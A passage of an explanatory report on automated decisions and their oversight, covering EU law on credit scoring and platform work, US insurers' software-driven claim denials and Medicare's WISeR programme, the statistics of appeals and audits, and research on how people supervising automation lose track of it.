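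EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In August, IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reported that they were still working on it. The rule will probably protect drivers more than Article 22 does, but Uber will need staff at all hours, or some dishonest drivers will keep working until someone reads their files. If Uber hires too few people, the reviews could become a formality again.

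The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates the system more than the individual decision. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand a system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that decide whether to end someone's work contract or that monitor a worker's performance. But the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough.

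These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems, as the National Law Review reported. They may not cover all the software Uber used. The Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover a program that closes every account below a certain rating. Article 22 and the Platform Work Directive would still apply to that program, because neither depends on whether the software counts as artificial intelligence.

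## Credit scores, and what a refused applicant must be told

Uber both ran the software and closed the accounts, so its drivers knew which company to sue. When a bank refuses a loan, it has often relied on a score calculated by a separate company, a credit bureau. The bureau can say that it only supplied a number, and the bank can say that it doesn't know how the bureau calculated it.

### How a score becomes a refusal

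SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, holds records on 67.9 million people and answers about 320,000 inquiries a day, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Banks, landlords and phone companies use it to check applicants. SCHUFA's software assigns an applicant to a group of people with similar characteristics, then uses the group's past behaviour to predict how likely the applicant is to pay.

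In July 2018 a woman the courts call OQ applied for a €5,000 loan from EasyCredit, a service of the German lender TeamBank. SCHUFA sent TeamBank a score of 85.96%. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments and OQ had met her mortgage commitments.

A score of 86% may be too low for a loan, even though it sounds high. If it is the probability of repayment, about 14 of every 100 similar borrowers would fail to repay, which could easily cost a lender more than it earns in interest from the other 86. OQ may well have been one of the 86, but the refusal can't show whether she was, because someone who gets no loan never gets to repay it.

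SCHUFA had calculated the score with a scorecard built for TeamBank from TeamBank's own records of customers who had defaulted. EasyCredit attracts riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans, so this scorecard made harsher predictions than SCHUFA's standard score for banks. OQ's result therefore depended partly on earlier EasyCredit customers, much as English pupils' grades in 2020 depended on earlier pupils at their schools.

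OQ asked SCHUFA to explain her score and delete some records she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to list the factors or their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. TeamBank argued that the score was only one consideration, along with income, debts and other factors.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020. OQ took the case to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret the law.

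### When the score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, and Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in them. If only TeamBank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score. TeamBank might have that duty, but lenders generally don't have the information.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, closed this gap. The judges held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. They reasoned that a "decision" can include the result of a calculation, and that software alone had produced this one. The score also affected people significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

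As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court for that description of how lenders behave. If a lender often approved people with low scores, the bureau's calculation might not count as a decision. Applicants can rarely see how heavily a lender relied on a score, so a bureau can still dispute this point and leave them to look for evidence. In OQ's case, the Wiesbaden court later found that TeamBank relied on the score enough for the calculation to count as a decision, even if TeamBank also considered other factors. TeamBank checked the score for every application and had a scorecard made specially for these loans.

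### The refused phone contract

The SCHUFA judgment made bureaus responsible for explaining such scores, but it did not settle what an explanation must contain. The CJEU considered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

An Austrian phone company refused a contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The bureau explained to CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. From that score, CK could reasonably have concluded that the phone company had made a mistake.

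In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the bureau had to explain its assessment or give proper reasons for not doing so. The bureau provided nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had already done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed at least:

- the personal data the bureau had used
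- the mathematical formula
- the value the bureau had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the bureau to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's. With all this, CK could have recalculated her own score and checked whether the bureau used that formula for other people.

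The CJEU required an explanation that is easier to read but harder to verify. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and why it produced their result. The bureau must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the bureau used and how.

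Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU cited guidelines from European regulators, which say that a company need not always disclose its full algorithm. But a company can't refuse to explain a system just because it is complicated.

This standard suits most applicants, who want a reason they can understand. But a bureau could give CK a clear and plausible account that was false, and she would have no calculation to check it against. The conflicting scores in her own case show that this worry is reasonable. The CJEU said Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the favourable score and the real assessment, but CK would probably need a regulator or a court to confirm that explanation.

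The right to an explanation does not cover whether the underlying data are correct. The CJEU treated checking accuracy as part of a separate right to see one's personal data. An applicant who suspects a mistake should ask for the data as well as the explanation.

### How courts weigh trade secrets

Bureaus have a reasonable case for some secrecy. SCHUFA says it built its scoring on decades of statistical analysis, which a competitor could quickly copy from the formula. Hesse's data protection commissioner accepted this argument when rejecting OQ's complaint in 2020, according to PPC Land. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if doing so would reveal a company's trade secrets.

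The CJEU ruled that secrecy can't justify telling an applicant nothing, and that a country can't rule out access in advance with a general exclusion like Austria's. A bureau that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see, so the bureau no longer has the final say. A judge who has the formula can also check whether the bureau's plain-language explanation is true.

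But applicants get this protection only if they complain and persist, and few people would persist as long as CK did over a €10 phone contract. She won her first ruling in October 2019 and was still in court in February 2025.

### Austrian rulings since 2025

Austria's data protection authority, the DSB (2025), responded to the judgment within two weeks with a circular on credit scoring. The authority said a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and that the answer must address the individual's own case. That May, according to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), an Austrian court applied the CJEU's standard and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

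Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can demand an explanation. In June 2026 it considered the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and their software can refuse automatically. A lower court had ordered the bureau to explain the score because it could have affected him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision about him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof had taken the same view in earlier cases.

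This reading follows the text of the GDPR, which ties the right to an actual automated decision, and it spares bureaus from explaining every routine inquiry. But customers may not know that a decision happened. If an online shop leaves "pay by invoice" off the list of options, the customer sees an ordinary payment page and no refusal, and the bureau may not know what the shop did with the score. Someone would have to find that out from the shop before the bureau had to explain anything.

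### German rulings since 2025

German courts disagreed with one another within weeks of the CJEU's judgment. LG München II's *Endurteil v. 04.04.2025* (2025), a ruling by a regional court in Munich, held that there had been no automated decision, so the bureau did not have to explain its logic. It also accepted trade secrecy as a defence. Later that month, LG Bayreuth's *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025) required the bureau to explain which data had affected the score, how, and with what weight, and rejected trade secrecy as a defence.

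The regional court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man whose SCHUFA score had prevented him from renting a home or getting insurance, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*.

OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled in her favour on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after TeamBank refused the loan. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must tell her which data it used, rank them by their influence on the score, and explain why they help to predict repayment. It must also tell her whether her neighbourhood counted, and explain how changes in the data would have altered the result and why a score of 85.96% meant a high risk. SCHUFA may keep its formula and comparison groups secret.

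The ranking would be particularly useful because it shows an applicant which records to check first, but OQ still had to wait for it. According to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, the court ordered Hesse's data protection commissioner to act against SCHUFA and let him choose how, rather than ordering SCHUFA to do anything directly. The court also allowed an appeal.

The CJEU may rule on credit scoring again. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reported another request for a ruling on automated credit checks.

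### Explaining a refusal by what would have changed it

The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different data would have changed her result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, which usually names the smallest change that would have altered a decision. For example, a lender might say that it would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned €5,000 more. Neither the applicant nor the lender needs to know how the model works internally, because software can find such a change by adjusting the inputs a little at a time until the decision changes.

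In this invented example, a lender scores applicants out of 100 and approves anyone with at least 50. The last column below shows how much each item alone would have to change for the applicant to pass.

| Item | Rule | Applicant's record | Points | Change that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 5 points a year, up to 15 | 2 years | 10 | 1 more year (total 50) |
| Age of oldest bank account | 2 points a year, up to 20 | 5 years | 10 | 3 more years (total 51) |
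| Loan requests in the past year | 15 points, minus 5 for each | 1 request | 10 | No requests (total 50) |
| Unpaid bills | 25 points if none, otherwise 0 | 1 bill | 0 | No unpaid bill (total 70) |
| Neighbourhood's repayment record | 25 points if good, 15 if poor | Poor | 15 | A good record (total 55) |
| **Total** | | | **45** | |

The applicant is five points short. Either a year at the same address or one fewer loan request would add exactly five. The lender has to decide which change is smaller, but there is no natural way to compare them. Suppose it chooses the loan request and says, "We would have approved you if you had not applied for another loan in the past year." This is true, and it is useful because the applicant can wait until the old request no longer counts and then apply again.

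Suppose the unpaid bill belongs to someone else with the same name. The correct score was 70, so the lender should have approved the loan the first time. The explanation didn't mention the bill, so the applicant has no reason to ask about it. The applicant waits a few months and passes, but the mistake is still on file and could cause another refusal.

The explanation also doesn't reveal that the applicant lost 10 points because of how the neighbours pay their bills. Even an explanation that named the neighbourhood wouldn't show whether the rule is fair, because that depends on whether the neighbourhood helps to predict repayment and whether it stands in for something else, such as ethnicity. German law forbids scores based only on addresses, but a score that combines an address with other data can be legal.

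Some counterfactuals are also bad advice. Moving to a better neighbourhood, which is enough to pass in the table, would leave the applicant's total at 45. The applicant would gain 10 points for the neighbourhood but lose 10 because the time at the current address would reset to zero. The calculation changes one item and holds the others constant, which people often can't do in real life.

### Passing next time and contesting the last decision

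Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that such explanations are much better at helping people pass next time, which philosophers call "recourse", than at helping them contest a decision already made. To contest a decision, people need information they can use to demand that someone reverse or at least review it. Huang and Grote require this information to show a serious possibility of error, which is a fairly low standard.

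Advice on how to get approved has to concern things applicants can change, such as the loan they request, while complaints about discrimination usually concern things they can't easily change, such as race, sex or age. Huang and Grote think an applicant who would have got the loan with a different race and everything else the same has good reason to demand a review, even if a smaller change to something else would also have been enough.

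Finding such a problem can take many explanations. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant who would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but would have got an interview as a white man. Checking each characteristic separately would miss this. With three characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain less iron. But this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. A counterfactual that mentions his diet could help him show that the model's reasoning doesn't apply to him, but only if he knows enough medicine to see the connection.

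For errors in the data, Huang and Grote recommend the simpler remedy of showing applicants their records and asking whether they are right. They imagine a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. Showing applicants their records would also have caught the unpaid bill in the points example, and this is why the separate right to see one's data matters so much.

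Lenders also have a reason to choose explanations that cause them no trouble, a practice the philosophers Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". The lender in the example could truthfully mention the loan request every time and never the neighbourhood. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require the explanation that best helps the applicant understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote don't think this is enough, because race could have changed the result without being the main reason for it.

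They propose letting applicants choose which changes to test, with help from a trained case worker and a limit on the number of tests. An applicant who suspected the neighbourhood rule could then ask about it directly. Without the limit, someone could ask enough questions to reconstruct the model or infer private information. In the points example, a dozen or so questions would reveal most of the table if the lender gave the new total each time. That would disclose the formula that the Wiesbaden court let SCHUFA keep secret.

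### Objections to a right to an explanation

Some philosophers doubt that individual explanations are worth this much effort. Huang and Grote report that Karlan and Kugelberg reject the right to an explanation, partly because it demands more openness from software than institutions normally provide about their decisions. Taylor would rather assess how such systems affect society. In earlier work, Grote and Paulo argued that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to use these explanations, and suggested that independent institutions should check models for safety, roughly as they do with medicines.

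Huang and Grote accept that paying case workers could make their proposal expensive, and that people who are already well off may be best at using explanations to improve their scores. But they object that the alternatives leave individuals with no part in defending their own interests.

Both sides are right about different kinds of error. An independent body with the formula and thousands of results could discover that a rule based on neighbourhood was unfair, which one applicant could hardly prove. But it wouldn't know that an unpaid bill belonged to someone else with the same name, which the applicant would see at once. So it makes sense to show every refused applicant the data and the main factors, and to have a regulator examine the rule. Case workers could then concentrate on the harder individual cases.

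SCHUFA may make some of this help unnecessary. In April 2025 it announced a new score that replaces more than 250 possible factors with twelve criteria, each with a published number of points. People could calculate their own scores by hand and test as many changes as they liked. They still couldn't tell from the published table whether the points were justified. A lender with unusually risky customers might prefer a score based on its own records, as TeamBank did, and applicants couldn't use the public table to understand a refusal based on that score.

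## Health insurance denials, and what appeals reveal

People refused a loan seldom find out whether the lender was wrong about them. Americans are more likely to find out when a health insurer refuses to pay for care, because they can usually appeal and have someone review the case. Most appeals against private Medicare insurers succeed, which suggests that most of the appealed denials were wrong. Patients appeal only a small share of denials, so the results provide little evidence about the rest.

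An insurer can deny a claim for care the patient has already had, or deny prior authorization, which is approval before the care takes place. Insurers increasingly use software for both kinds of decision. Cigna, UnitedHealth and the federal Medicare programme all say that clinicians have a part in the denials, but the evidence about what those clinicians do varies a great deal.

### Cigna's bulk denials

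In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden had a blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it. Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter carried the signature of a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that she had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

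Cigna's PXDX system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", uses a list of which tests and treatments Cigna will pay for with each illness. If the test or treatment on a claim isn't listed for the patient's diagnosis, the software marks the claim for denial. According to former employees, a medical director then signs the denials in batches without opening any patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

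Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours.

The speed changed which claims were worth denying. An ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor look at the claim, can cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often paid for cheap tests instead. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its officials estimated that this would produce over 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test even though they also expected it to "create a negative customer experience".

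Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said it found claims that Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each by hand would add to the cost of medicine. He has a point about cost, since other customers help pay for unnecessary tests. A list of accepted diagnoses is also a sensible way to find doubtful claims, but nobody opened the patient's file, which may contain the reason for an unusual test.

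Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It also said that nobody had been denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. This is true of the test already done, but a patient who has just paid an unexpected bill may hesitate to have another test.

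Cigna members sued in California, arguing that the company had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, according to The Hospitalist. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue.

### UnitedHealth's estimates of nursing-home stays

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, lets its members choose a private insurer through Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth is the largest of these insurers, and its members often need some weeks in a nursing home after leaving hospital. A company it bought in 2020, naviHealth, developed software called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing them with records of similar past patients. The estimates can be right on average and still be much too short for someone who recovers slowly.

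In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Lokken broke his leg and ankle at 91. His family says UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after 19 days of therapy, and that they then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died about a year later.

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth let the software override doctors' judgement and told its staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. If that target applied to each patient, staff could have varied a 20-day stay by only about five hours. UnitedHealth replied that it does not use the tool, nH Predict, to decide coverage. It said the tool is a guide for telling families and carers what help a patient may need, and that its medical directors make the decisions under Medicare's criteria.

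In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. He let the families continue their breach of contract claims because UnitedHealth's plan documents said clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions. He did not rule on whether clinical staff and doctors had made them. The families have to rely on what the insurer promised its customers, whereas the drivers in the Uber cases had a right to human involvement under European data protection law.

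### Medicare's payments for refusals

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom requires prior authorization. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began testing it more widely in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, runs until the end of 2031. In each state, a technology company uses artificial intelligence to help check requests for services such as steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. CMS chose services with a history of fraud or overuse.

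Doctors can treat the patient and send in the bill without asking the company for approval first, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays. If they do ask and the company refuses, they can resubmit the request as often as they like and discuss it with one of the company's clinicians.

A formal appeal is harder because it is available only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the doctor must first give the patient a notice that Medicare may not cover the treatment. Patients who can't risk the bill will probably go without the treatment, which leaves them with no denied claim to appeal.

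The companies earn money only from refusals. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation for a refused request:

1. CMS takes the average amount Medicare spends when patients in that area receive the service.
2. It makes a deduction for savings that earlier checks would have produced anyway.
3. It pays the company 25% of what remains, adjusted for the quality of the company's work.

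Suppose the average is $1,000 and the deduction is 10%. The company then earns $225 for refusing a request, before the quality adjustment, and nothing for approving one. It loses the payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the company approves it, or if an appeal succeeds.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that several safeguards discourage wrong refusals. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. The reviewing company bears the cost of each resubmission but can be paid only once per patient for a service. CMS also audits the decisions, and it can reduce the company's payments or remove it from the programme if its decisions are inaccurate.

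The reduction may be small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about WISeR, found that low quality scores cut payments by 5% to 10%. In the example, that would leave the company with $203 to $214. A wrong refusal that nobody challenges is therefore almost as profitable as a right one, unless the company makes so many that CMS removes the company. So CMS needs a way to find mistakes when patients don't appeal, although this doesn't prove that any company refuses care for money.

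### The first results from WISeR

Delays were the most obvious early problem. CMS expects an answer within three days, but one request went unanswered for 83 days, according to records obtained by EFF. According to a report by Sen. Cantwell's office, the University of Washington's medical system was waiting 15 to 20 days for answers in April, compared with three days for routine requests before the programme. Nearly 100 of its patients were waiting for steroid injections.

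Healthcare Dive reported in June that CMS had ordered Virtix, which handles Washington's requests, to submit a plan for correcting its delays. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that CMS's findings concerned Virtix's performance, not the accuracy of its software. EFF's records show that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and that two of the companies together refused over 20,000. These counts don't show how many requests deserved approval.

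The figures from Texas are also hard to interpret. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, citing the *Washington Post*, gives an initial approval rate of about 62%, which rose to 84% after a physician's review. So about 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first were approved later. If the physicians were the company's own reviewers, checking requests the software had not approved, they changed the outcome for more than half of them. But HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* describes the 62% as requests approved on the treating doctor's first try. In that case, many patients had to wait while their doctors contested a refusal. Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and is never used to deny care.

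Whether 84% is low depends on the comparison. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers fully approved about 92% of requests in 2024 (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). For the few services that already needed prior authorization in traditional Medicare, the rate was about 77%. Neither group of services is the same as the one WISeR covers.

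The best evidence so far of the programme's effect comes from Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% in the first six months, and other services in the programme by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not need authorization, so the programme probably caused most of the fall.

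Neprash said they couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The refusals and appeals would not settle this either, because some doctors may have decided that an injection wasn't worth the paperwork and never requested it, leaving no refusal to examine.

Congress is divided about WISeR. The House Appropriations Committee voted in June to block its funding, according to Becker's ASC's *Physicians vs. prior authorization*, but a similar measure did not make it into the final law the year before. Senate Republicans defeated an attempt by Democrats to end the programme that summer. TechTarget reports that CMS still plans to add more services.

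### How many patients appeal

The fullest figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage. Insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. About 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded at least in part, and nobody appealed the other 3.6 million or so denials.

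Denial, appeal and reversal rates vary widely between companies. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%. People appealed 19.9% of denials by CVS but 1.6% of those by Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals. Kaiser reversed 51.0% of the denials people appealed, and Centene reversed 95.5%.

These figures combine decisions by people and by software, so readers can't tell from them whether software makes more mistakes than people. KFF also warns that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document. A reviewer may be following the rules when denying a request that lacks a necessary scan, and also when approving it after the scan arrives. The patient has still waited longer for care that the insurer eventually agreed to cover.

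### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Applied to 1,000 denials, the Medicare Advantage rates give the following numbers. The last column assumes that every ruling on appeal was correct.

| What happened | Denials | Wrong denials |
|---|---|---|
| Patient appealed and won | 93 | 93 |
| Patient appealed and lost | 22 | 0 |
| Nobody appealed | 885 | Between 0 and 885 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **Between 93 and 978** |

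The overturn rate is 93 out of 115 appeals, or about 81%. The error rate is the share of all 1,000 denials that were wrong. It could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 unappealed denials were right, to 97.8%, if they were all wrong. The appeals alone can't narrow this range, because nobody examined those 885 cases.

Two insurers can have the same results on appeal and very different error rates. Suppose each denies 1,000 requests.

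| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 100 | 500 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 80 | 80 |
| Appeals against correct denials | 20 | 20 |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 80% |
| Error rate | 10% | 50% |

Insurer B makes five times as many mistakes as Insurer A, but most of its patients don't appeal, so a regulator who saw only the appeals couldn't tell the two companies apart.

People with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, because a doctor is more likely to spend an hour on an appeal that looks winnable. But patients also give up because they are ill, don't understand the letter or would rather pay a small bill than argue. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial, and most of the tests on its list cost a few hundred dollars. Decisions that nobody appeals can still be wrong, as in Michigan, where the unemployment agency reversed 70% of the unappealed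 fraud findings it reviewed.

The *Lokken* complaint makes the mistake in the other direction. It claims that nH Predict has an error rate of about 90%, because patients who appealed UnitedHealth's denials won about nine times out of ten. It also says only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the number of wrong denials could be anything from 18 to 9,998. The figures are a reason to suspect the denials that people appealed, but they barely narrow the range of possible overall error rates.

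Rulings on appeal can be wrong too. When van Terheyden first appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have shown one without a test. An independent doctor reversed the decision seven months after the test. If van Terheyden had stopped after the first appeal, the table would have counted his denial as correct.

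### Auditing the denials that nobody appealed

A random audit can estimate how many unchallenged denials were wrong. Suppose auditors choose 100 of the 885 unchallenged denials at random and find that 20 were wrong. The best estimate is that 20% of all 885 were wrong, or 177. Adding the 93 that patients overturned gives 270 wrong denials out of 1,000, or 27%.

The auditors' sample could differ from the full set of cases by chance. With a sample of 100, a standard 95% range for the total runs from about 21% to 35%. That is still wide, but much narrower than 9% to 98%, and the auditors had to read only 100 files.

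Auditors have to review a random sample of files. If the insurer picks the files, or auditors read only cases that led to complaints, the sample will have the same problem as appeals, which is that it may not represent the other cases. Auditors also need more information than the file the software used. If the file has no scan in it, a denial for lack of a scan will look justified, so the auditors have to ask the treating doctor whether one existed.

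CMS already audits WISeR decisions, so it can find unchallenged mistakes more easily than most insurers' customers can. But in June, members of Congress were still asking when it would release the results. Their letter (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026) also asked for the number of requests approved, refused and dismissed in each state. Approval and appeal rates would be useful, but only a random audit of the refusals could estimate how many were wrong, including those nobody appealed.

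### When an audit finds no errors

If auditors check 100 random denials and all of them are right, the system may still have made a few mistakes among the denials they didn't check. Under the statistical "rule of three," if a random sample of n decisions contains no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The reasoning is short. If the true error rate is p, each randomly chosen decision has a probability of 1 − p of being right, so the chance that all n are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

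(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np). Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

| Decisions checked, with no errors | Limit from the rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

The 95% confidence level describes the sampling method. If the true error rate were 1% or more, fewer than one in 20 random samples of 300 would contain no errors. The 95% is not the probability that this system's error rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what else people knew about the system.

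Even a low limit on the error rate can allow a great deal of harm. If 1% of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage denials were wrong, that would be 41,000 wrong denials.

The rule depends on a few assumptions:

- The auditors choose the decisions at random and independently from all those they want to judge. Checking 300 denials that one doctor signed on one afternoon mostly tells them about that afternoon.
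- They recognise every error they see. If they would notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n.
- They find no errors at all. With a single error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.
- They decide how many cases to check before they start, so they can't stop at a convenient moment.

Even a proper sample can miss a fault that affects a small group. Suppose the software wrongly denies every request from patients with a rare disease, and their requests make up one in 200 denials. A random sample of 300 denials has about a 22% chance of including none of theirs. The auditors could then correctly report an overall error rate below 1%, although the software was wrong about these patients every time. To check how it treats them, the auditors would need a separate sample from that group.

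The result also applies only to the system as it was when it made those decisions. A company may update its model, change its list of accepted diagnoses or tell its staff to work faster. The accidental change to the UK's liver allocation software lasted only eight days, so an audit every three months could easily have missed it. The auditors have to draw new cases after a significant change.

### Wrongful approvals

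These calculations cover only denials. Software can also approve care the patient doesn't need, and these mistakes never appear in appeals because the patient and the doctor got what they asked for. Medicare may then pay for an unnecessary operation, and the patient takes on its risks. CMS gives preventing such care as a main reason for WISeR, and it is a good reason for services such as implanted nerve stimulators.

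An insurer could therefore prevent all appeals by approving every request. Something similar nearly happened in Ohio. About a month before WISeR began, Innovaccer, the company responsible for that state, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve all requests automatically until it was. Under that plan, nobody in Ohio would have had a refusal to appeal, even if many requests were unjustified.

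The number of wrongful approvals could be large even if the rate is low. Medicare Advantage insurers fully approved 48.7 million requests in 2024. If only 1% of those were mistakes, insurers wrongly approved 487,000 requests, more than all the denials that patients overturned. Auditors would have to sample approvals separately to estimate the actual rate.

WISeR includes a limited check of this kind. Doctors and suppliers who make at least 10 requests and have 90% of them approved can become exempt from review. The companies can then request records for up to 10 of each exempt provider's claims a year and use other reasonable means of checking. If a company chose 10 of a doctor's claims at random and found them all justified, as many as a quarter of the doctor's claims could still be unjustified.

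## What people catch when they check automated decisions

An audit of insurance denials finds mistakes after patients have already gone without care. Many safeguards instead rely on a person to catch mistakes before a decision takes effect. Under WISeR, a clinician must confirm each refusal, and at Uber, two employees had to agree before closing an account. Experiments can measure how well people do this because the researchers know which answers are wrong and often planted the errors themselves.

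### Losing track of a process that runs by itself

Much of the early research was on pilots and control-room operators. People who only supervise a machine tend to become slower to notice when it fails and worse at taking over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment in which people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying rules. After the program failed, people who understood less of the situation took longer to decide what to do. People who had kept more control over the task lost less of their understanding. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was that people had stopped working things out and were passively taking in what the program did.

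Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, looked for a better way to divide work between people and computers. Thirty university students used a simulation in which they had to eliminate as many coloured boxes as possible before the boxes reached the centre of the screen. The simulation had ten versions, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the versions in between, the student and the computer split four jobs: watching the screen, working out strategies, choosing one and carrying it out. In some runs the automation cut out at random moments and left the student in control for a minute.

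Students dealt with the most boxes when they worked out the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out, and with fewer when the computer also suggested strategies. Software that recommends a decision for an official to approve reverses these roles, because it works out the answer and the official only puts it into effect.

Even experienced professionals can miss problems when an automated warning system fails. In a 2005 experiment, air traffic controllers used a device that warned them of possible conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer of them noticed the conflict than when controllers did the whole job by hand.

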